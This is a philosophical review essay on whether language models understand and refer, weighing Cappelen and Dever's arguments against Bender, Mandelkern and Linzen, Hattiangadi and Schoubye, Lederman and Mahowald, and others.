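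Cappelen and Dever claim only that behaving as if one understood is strong evidence of understanding, not that it is all there is to understanding. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could have been standing there. Similarly, the Chinese Room shows at most that good answers could mislead us. A sceptic who wants to establish more than this has to name something that we have and the models lack, and show that understanding requires it. Bender and Koller attempt this by arguing that the models have had no access to communicative intents. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that Bender and Koller may not be relying on anyone's reaction to the octopus story.

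In chapter 3, Cappelen and Dever argue that users' judgements should count as evidence. They say people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and would put our accuracy at "well over 99%, if pressed". We don't think that the refrigerator has beliefs or that the neighbours have none. When people use this ability on language models, they judge that the models are saying things and acting intentionally. Cappelen and Dever take these judgements as strong evidence, which we should accept unless there is evidence to the contrary.

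Bender, Gebru and colleagues have a rival explanation for the same judgements. If people automatically read an intent into fluent text, they will find one in ChatGPT's answers whether or not it is there, so their judgements are poor evidence that the intent exists.

Cappelen and Dever consider the obvious precedent, ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn its users' remarks into questions. They think it fooled people only briefly, if at all. In one well-known transcript, a company vice-president who did not know he was typing to a program wrote "this is ridiculous" after four sentences from ELIZA. People have talked to today's models for far longer, and the impression of a mind has not worn off. This is a reasonable answer about ELIZA, but our excellent record of judging what has a mind comes almost entirely from easy cases, such as neighbours, dogs and refrigerators. Until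 recently, nearly everything that could hold a long conversation in English was human, so we have had little chance to learn how well we judge a fluent talker that has no mind.

Cappelen and Dever discuss a version of this worry in a footnote. Perhaps we detect people and then infer that they have minds, in which case our track record with people would tell us little about machines. They reply that we readily attribute mental states to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But a story usually makes it clear that the creature has a mind, so we have little to detect.

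In Chapter 4, Cappelen and Dever argue that people mean what they say about chatbots. Someone who complains that the refrigerator is angry will take it back if asked whether refrigerators can really get angry, but someone who says that ChatGPT explained how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it, and probably repeat the directions. Cappelen and Dever also reject the idea that users are playing make-believe, as children do when they use sticks as swords. Children get tired and stop, or disagree about what it means when a stick breaks, and nothing like this happens with ChatGPT.

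These are good arguments that users are sincere, but Bender thinks users are sincerely mistaken. Cappelen and Dever reply mainly that so large an error would be surprising, given how many people across many language communities make the same judgement. But widespread agreement is weak evidence if the error comes from a disposition that everyone shares. For example, nearly everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon, even though its size doesn't change. Cappelen and Dever also cite a study by Cheng and colleagues (2024), which examined more than 600,000 research papers and found that humanising language was increasing, especially in papers about language models. Bender and Inie object to this kind of language because they think it hides the technology's limits.

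Users' judgements seem to be some evidence, and more than the critics allow. People ask follow-up questions, correct errors and act on the advice, and this would often go badly if the answers only seemed to fit. But such success is more direct evidence that the answers are good than that anyone intended them.

### The argument in reverse

Bender and Koller start with a theory of meaning, as Cappelen and Dever did in 2021, but reach the opposite conclusion. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever say of this method, "We no longer think that's the way to approach these issues." They now set two arguments against each other. In both, C stands for whatever conditions something must meet to talk about the world.

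- **The critics:** if ChatGPT can talk about the world, it meets C. It does not meet C. So it cannot talk about the world.
- **Cappelen and Dever:** if ChatGPT can talk about the world, it meets C. It can talk about the world, since it told us that Paris is the capital of France. So it meets C.

Both arguments are valid and share a premise, so the choice between them depends on which of the other two premises is more certain. Cappelen and Dever point out that we knew people could talk about Paris long before anyone had a theory of reference, and that every such theory is still controversial. A biologist finds some frogs and studies them without first settling what makes something a frog. They think the same goes for language models, and that ChatGPT's abilities are now evidence for externalism, which was previously used to argue for those abilities.

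The comparison with frogs is helpful, but people also sincerely classed whales as fish for centuries, and it took a theory to correct the mistake. Cappelen and Dever grant that a later theory could likewise overturn their starting observations. Goldstein and Levinstein still prefer to begin with theories. They survey several accounts of mental representation and find strong evidence that language models satisfy the main conditions, but they think it is an open question whether the models have stable enough tendencies to act to count as having beliefs and desires. So one can reject Bender and Koller's conclusion without accepting Cappelen and Dever's method.

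The reverse argument also has a drawback. If a critic shows that talking about the world requires something further, Cappelen and Dever can conclude that ChatGPT has that too. They openly accept this and call the critic an "ally" for adding another step to the argument. They first give other answers to the objection that desires require pleasure, but their last resort is to conclude that language models feel the relevant kind of pleasure. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt that ChatGPT answered the question.

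### Learning from more than text

Bender and Koller's argument is about systems that learn from form alone, and they said that a learner that also had some grounding might learn some meaning. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, the blogger segyges objects that the argument no longer applies to any major model, because developers have trained these models on images as well as text since at least GPT-4, in 2023. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrot paper, has distinguished language models from "AI systems", which she says are not stochastic parrots.

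The additions have different effects. A captioned picture pairs an expression with something outside language, which is the sort of data the octopus never had. A model that has learned from such pairs can pick out the coconut among several objects, so it passes even the test that Cappelen and Dever think should not be required. Ratings from human users carry information about what people wanted when they asked, which is fairly close to what Bender and Koller mean by an intent, though it is the user's intent and not the model's. Tools matter most for the Java example, because a model that can run a program and read the result has exactly what the imaginary learner on GitHub lacked.

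Cappelen and Dever discuss the worry that a model can only rely on what people tell it and has no other source to check this against. They reply that testimony can be checked against more testimony. That was perhaps the best available answer for a model that had only text, but it isn't needed for a model that can use tools to take a measurement or test its own code.

None of these additions supplies the speaker that the 2021 paper said was missing, one who intends to communicate something and takes responsibility for its truth. Giving the octopus a camera would not supply one either. Cappelen and Dever consider the additions welcome but not essential, because they think the text had already connected the model to the world.

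## Whether a word's history is enough for a model to refer

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), the philosopher Mandelkern and the linguist Linzen also argue that text can connect a model to the world, but they don't start by assuming that the model understands anything. They ask only whether the words a model produces refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to things, as a speaker does.

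In their main example, adapted from Putnam, some ants crawling through the sand at a picnic happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same time Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts exactly those words. Luke is mistaken about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants aren't mistaken about anyone. An onlooker can read their pattern as a sentence, but the ants were not using one. The same would be true of a monkey that hit the right typewriter keys by luck.

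One might think that Luke differs from the ants because he knows who Peano was. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore suppose that he knows almost nothing. He had never heard of Peano until he read a very short article, which consisted of the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His only substantial belief about Peano is false, and it fits Gödel. Their argument then runs as follows:

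1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has no experience of him and could not tell him from Gödel.
2. So it is not knowledge or experience that makes the name refer. What matters is that Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.
3. A model's training text consists of words with histories of this kind. They have these histories whether or not the model has any access to them.
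4. So if developers train a model on Luke's article and it writes that Peano proved the theorem, its word "Peano" may refer to Peano too.

The last step is hedged with "may" because the model's use of the name must go back to Peano in the right way, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument that it does. Their evidence is that chatbots talk with us in apparently ordinary ways, which is some reason to count them as part of our speech community. One might object that members of a speech community must also draw the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that language models are good at just such connections between words.

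They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that shows him text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to pass on Luke's mistake about Peano, most of us would say he was referring to Peano. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that isolation alone prevents reference. But Izzy is human, and we naturally assume that he means something by his messages, so the case doesn't show that a writer with no intentions could refer.

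Mandelkern and Linzen are aware of this difficulty, which comes from Kripke's condition that whoever receives a name must intend to keep its reference. They conclude that this requires only an implicit intention to use words as one's community does, of the kind a small child has. It can't require an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because Luke refers to Peano even though his belief fits Gödel. It also can't require an explicit thought about what one's speech community uses "Peano" for, because hardly anyone has such thoughts. Luke has the implicit intention, unlike the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen call it "an open question" whether a model could have it, and ask only that we don't hold models to a higher standard than children.

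### The standard theory and the revised one

Cappelen and Dever, like Mandelkern and Linzen, rely on facts outside the model, but the two pairs use them differently. In 2021, Cappelen and Dever revised the standard theories because they thought them too human-centred for machines. Mandelkern and Linzen keep the standard theory and ask whether models satisfy it. Their approach suits language models, which take their words from people, better than it would suit SmartCredit. But they have to leave the question of intentions open, whereas someone who revises the theory can try to remove the condition that requires intentions. Cappelen and Max Deutsch argue for something like this in "Reference Without Deference" (2024).

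By 2025 Cappelen and Dever no longer needed either approach to establish that models refer, because they took it as given that ChatGPT can talk about Paris. They also claimed that it has beliefs, understanding and intentions.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, classes both pairs as basing reference on communicative chains rather than on a model's internal picture of the world. He objects that this is too permissive, because any model trained on human text would count as referring, even one that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. He also imagines two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates doors with slamming and the other because it associates them with Benny. They have the same causal history, but the first seems to understand the sentence better.

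These are good objections to the view that a word's history is enough for understanding. But Mandelkern and Linzen make no claim about understanding, and Luke refers to Peano after learning almost nothing. Cappelen and Dever do claim that ChatGPT understands, but their evidence is how well it answers questions, and Søgaard's model of capital letters would not answer any.

### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

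Ostertag raises a more technical objection in *Language Models and Externalism*. He calls the view that a word's history by itself explains its reference "naïve externalism", and thinks it cannot explain even what "water" refers to.

He relies on an idea about explanation from the philosopher Peter Lipton. To explain why one thing happened and not another, we have to cite a difference between the two cases. Suppose we ask why John developed paresis when José and Maryan did not. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. John's untreated syphilis is still a good explanation, because the other two had no syphilis.

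An externalist can explain in this way why "water" refers to H2O and not to Twin Earth's XYZ, since people on Earth have been in contact with H2O and never with XYZ. But the word's history doesn't explain why it refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because whenever people used the word in front of some water, there was oxygen in front of them too.

Ostertag considers whether experts could determine what a word like "water" refers to. Chemists call pure H2O "water" and don't call pure oxygen "water". But they also use the word for what comes out of the tap, and even in the laboratory what they count as water varies with the experiment. The rest of us would have to defer to some of their uses and ignore others. Ostertag doesn't see how we could do this if, as the naïve externalist holds, our beliefs and abilities play no part in determining what our words refer to.

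He seems right that a bare causal history is not enough. But the same problem arises for everyone's use of "water", and nobody concludes that people fail to refer to water. Something in human practice must pick out the compound, perhaps the first users' interest in the stuff they drank and washed in. Mandelkern and Linzen could count such interests as part of the word's history. The model would then be using a word whose reference people had already settled. On this version, beliefs and intentions do help explain reference, but they can be those of people who died long ago.

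This doesn't show that the model meets Kripke's condition for receiving the word. Ostertag accepts that models could in principle refer if they had the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deferring to other people's usage. He doubts that either is the case.

### An internalist's reply

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to externalism itself. They point out that the theory was designed for names and for words such as "water". The history of "democracy" does not lead back to an object that someone once pointed at. "Here" and "us" depend on where the speaker is and whom the speaker means, and it is hard to say where a language model is. The objection is fair and limits the argument, whose examples are nearly all names and words for kinds of thing, but it doesn't affect names such as "Paris".

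They also hold, as P. F. Strawson did in 1950, that only people refer, not words. In their view, the ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same data, and we treat the message differently only because we suppose Luke meant something by it. A model means nothing by its words, so neither it nor its words can refer.

To reinforce this, Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences. Even if it became as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia, they think nothing of philosophical interest would obviously follow. But this example supports the externalist. The trails have no history of use, so on Mandelkern and Linzen's view this model's "Peano" would not refer to Peano, while the equally fluent Wikipedia model's might. The point about the reader's data is not very convincing either. A banknote is a forgery because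 of where it came from, even if a shopkeeper can't tell it from a real one.

Baggio and Murphy suggest that a model's text can be about Peano, or about electrons, although the model cannot refer to either. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, we need to be able to call this false, and they worry that we could not if the sentence had no connection with Peano. Their view is closer to their opponents' than it sounds, since Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim that the model refers either. The two sides still disagree, partly over whether to call the connection "reference" and partly over whether it comes from the word's history or from human minds.

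### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's outputs have no literal meaning. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and her listeners naturally take her to be talking about that. Most of us would still say that her statement was false. If so, her intention settles what she said, rather than the situation or her listeners' interpretation.

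They then argue that this holds for all words, not only ambiguous ones. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but may be about the back of a car in British English. Something about the speaker has to determine which language they are speaking.

For them, it is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and that one of these concepts leads her to say the word. She doesn't have to think about linguistic conventions. They argue that a model has nothing of this kind. Software first divides the text into tokens, which often don't correspond to words, and assigns each one a number. The model then represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever bat the writer had in mind. It learns only to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict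 the next one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer the appeal to deference in the same way. They agree with Kripke that a speaker cannot borrow a name without intending to. A person who picks up "Peano" from a webpage acquires a concept that explains her later uses of the name. If she also gave the name to her pet aardvark, she would need a second concept. They add that a general intention to speak like everyone else would not be enough, because everyone else uses "bat" for both the animal and the sports equipment.

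They reply separately to Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that a name refers to the dominant source of the information a system associates with it. A model that stores only facts about tokens has no information about Peano, they say, so Peano can't be the source of any. They also imagine that a famous boxer is the main source of the name "Muhammad" in the training text. On Cappelen and Dever's suggestion, a program that told some other Muhammad his credit score would then be talking about the boxer.

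The claim about vectors is the weakest part of this case, because it is true only of the model's first step. Later layers adjust each word's vector to fit the words around it. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", in which "kiwi" could mean the fruit or the bird. They cite Coenen and colleagues (2019), who found that BERT's adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. So a model can have an internal state that distinguishes the two kinds of bat and affects what it writes next, which is much of what Sita's concepts do for her. It could also make something like her mistake, if its vector for "bat" fell among the animals in a story about cricket. The boxer is less of a problem too, since a program that adjusts "Muhammad" to its context can associate the name with the customer's own records.

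Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that vectors are only numbers, which one could interpret in endless ways. But one could say the same of neural activity. If Sita's brain states are about bats partly because of her history, we need a reason why a model's history could not also help make its vectors about something.

The complaint about tokens is less serious than it looks. Baggio and Murphy also make it, noting that GPT-4's software splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". But Lederman and Mahowald point out that a photocopier responds only to patches of ink and still copies words. They argue that a process can likewise work on meaningless pieces and still reliably preserve larger patterns that have meaning.

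### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald also use the photocopier as a model of how a machine without intentions could produce meaningful text. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biography's author did, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. They call this derivative meaning, as opposed to the basic meaning of the author's text.

The meaning of a new sentence is harder to explain than that of a copied one. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks words at random from human text. Each word it copies would still refer, but if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be a fluke and would claim nothing. They think modern models are different because whether their output is intelligible depends on whether their training text is. A model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.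 A new sentence can therefore inherit the meanings of its words and the way they fit together.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model would learn exactly the same thing from a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. They conclude that models respond to statistics rather than intelligibility. But speakers of that language would understand the model's sentences, so the example changes what the text means while leaving it intelligible. An externalist expects identical models with different histories to mean different things.

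Cappelen and Dever deny that derivative meaning is second-rate. Suppose Alex learns some physics and thinks "Quarks come in three colours". Her thought has its content because the sentence already had it. If borrowing content in this way doesn't stop Alex from having beliefs, it shouldn't stop a model either.

Derivative meaning has a limit. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved with the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald also propose asking a model to draw a new picture with typed characters, name its parts and describe it. Nobody could have referred to those parts before,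 because they did not exist.

If the model has no intentions, the reference must come from some person's. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **The people who rate answers during training.** Models also produce apparently meaningful text without this training.
- **The developers.** One team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatting model's words referred.
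- **The user who writes the prompt.** A random process could have produced the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** This is the option they find most promising for someone who denies that models have intentions, and they credit a version of it to Cappelen and Dever, whose principle favours the interpretation from which we can learn most.

Lederman and Mahowald test the last option by imagining a species of frog that evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a sound like the English word "rain". We could learn about the weather from the croak, so the principle seems to give it a linguistic meaning, but it surely isn't a word. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the croak does carry a content about rain, as an alarm call may carry one about a predator, and that it isn't the English word because the frog didn't get it from English speakers.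 That reply would account for the frog but not for "Marion Starlight", which the model didn't get from English speakers either. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim to have shown that the problem is insoluble.

The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models have intentions. This evidence depends on the judgement that the name does refer. They have some sympathy with the alternative view that most of what models write has derivative meaning but the names they invent don't refer.

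### Evidence of an intention

Whether a model has the intention that Kripke required depends partly on what intentions are. Lederman and Mahowald discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of situations and is easy to use. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu reads French and holds office hours. We could predict this by supposing that the model believes what we told it, but nobody could work it out by hand from the model's billions of parameters. On this view ELIZA has no beliefs, desires or intentions, because we can predict its replies better from its simple rules. A model that contradicted itself about everything would also lack them.

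This standard is low enough that fish and spiders may well meet it. But it may be enough for Kripke's condition, if the intention that condition requires is as slight as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest. A critic who thinks intentions require consciousness will reject interpretationism from the start.

Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a model can reveal its mental states, and they argue that finding the right internal mechanism is not necessary. For example, someone who speaks grammatically may be using quick shortcuts that other people have corrected until the results obey the rules of grammar. A scientist who examined only this speaker's brain would find the shortcuts and miss the rules the speaker was following.

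They also argue that finding a mechanism is not enough. Researchers may find a part of an image-recognition network that responds most strongly to one pattern of pixels and call it a dog-snout detector, but it is the researchers who interpret the pattern as a picture of a snout. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that would not show that you were thinking about Argentina.

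This is also a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who rely partly on how different a model's processing looks from Sita's. It seems less damaging to the search for Kripke's intention. An externalist doesn't need a probe to discover that "Napoleon" is about the emperor, since the name's history is supposed to determine that. We want to know whether some state of the model keeps its use of the name in line with ours. Researchers can investigate this by changing the state and seeing what the model then writes. Cappelen and Dever allow that such findings, together with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about thought.

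Behaviour can provide evidence too. Søgaard reports a test from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, in which a chatbot that learns that experts don't apply a word to certain things should be disposed to stop doing so itself. Kripke's aardvark suggests another test. If a user says that "Napoleon" is now the name of her aardvark, a model should be able to discuss the animal's diet, answer a question about Waterloo without confusing the two, and return to the ordinary use of the name when she asks. Cappelen and Dever point out that models can already give a word a new meaning on request.

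A critic can say that the model only predicts what a speaker with such intentions would write. Baggio and Murphy similarly describe chatbots as playing characters who appear to have intentions. The critic would then have to explain what a child who passes the same tests has that the model lacks, and why using a name requires it.
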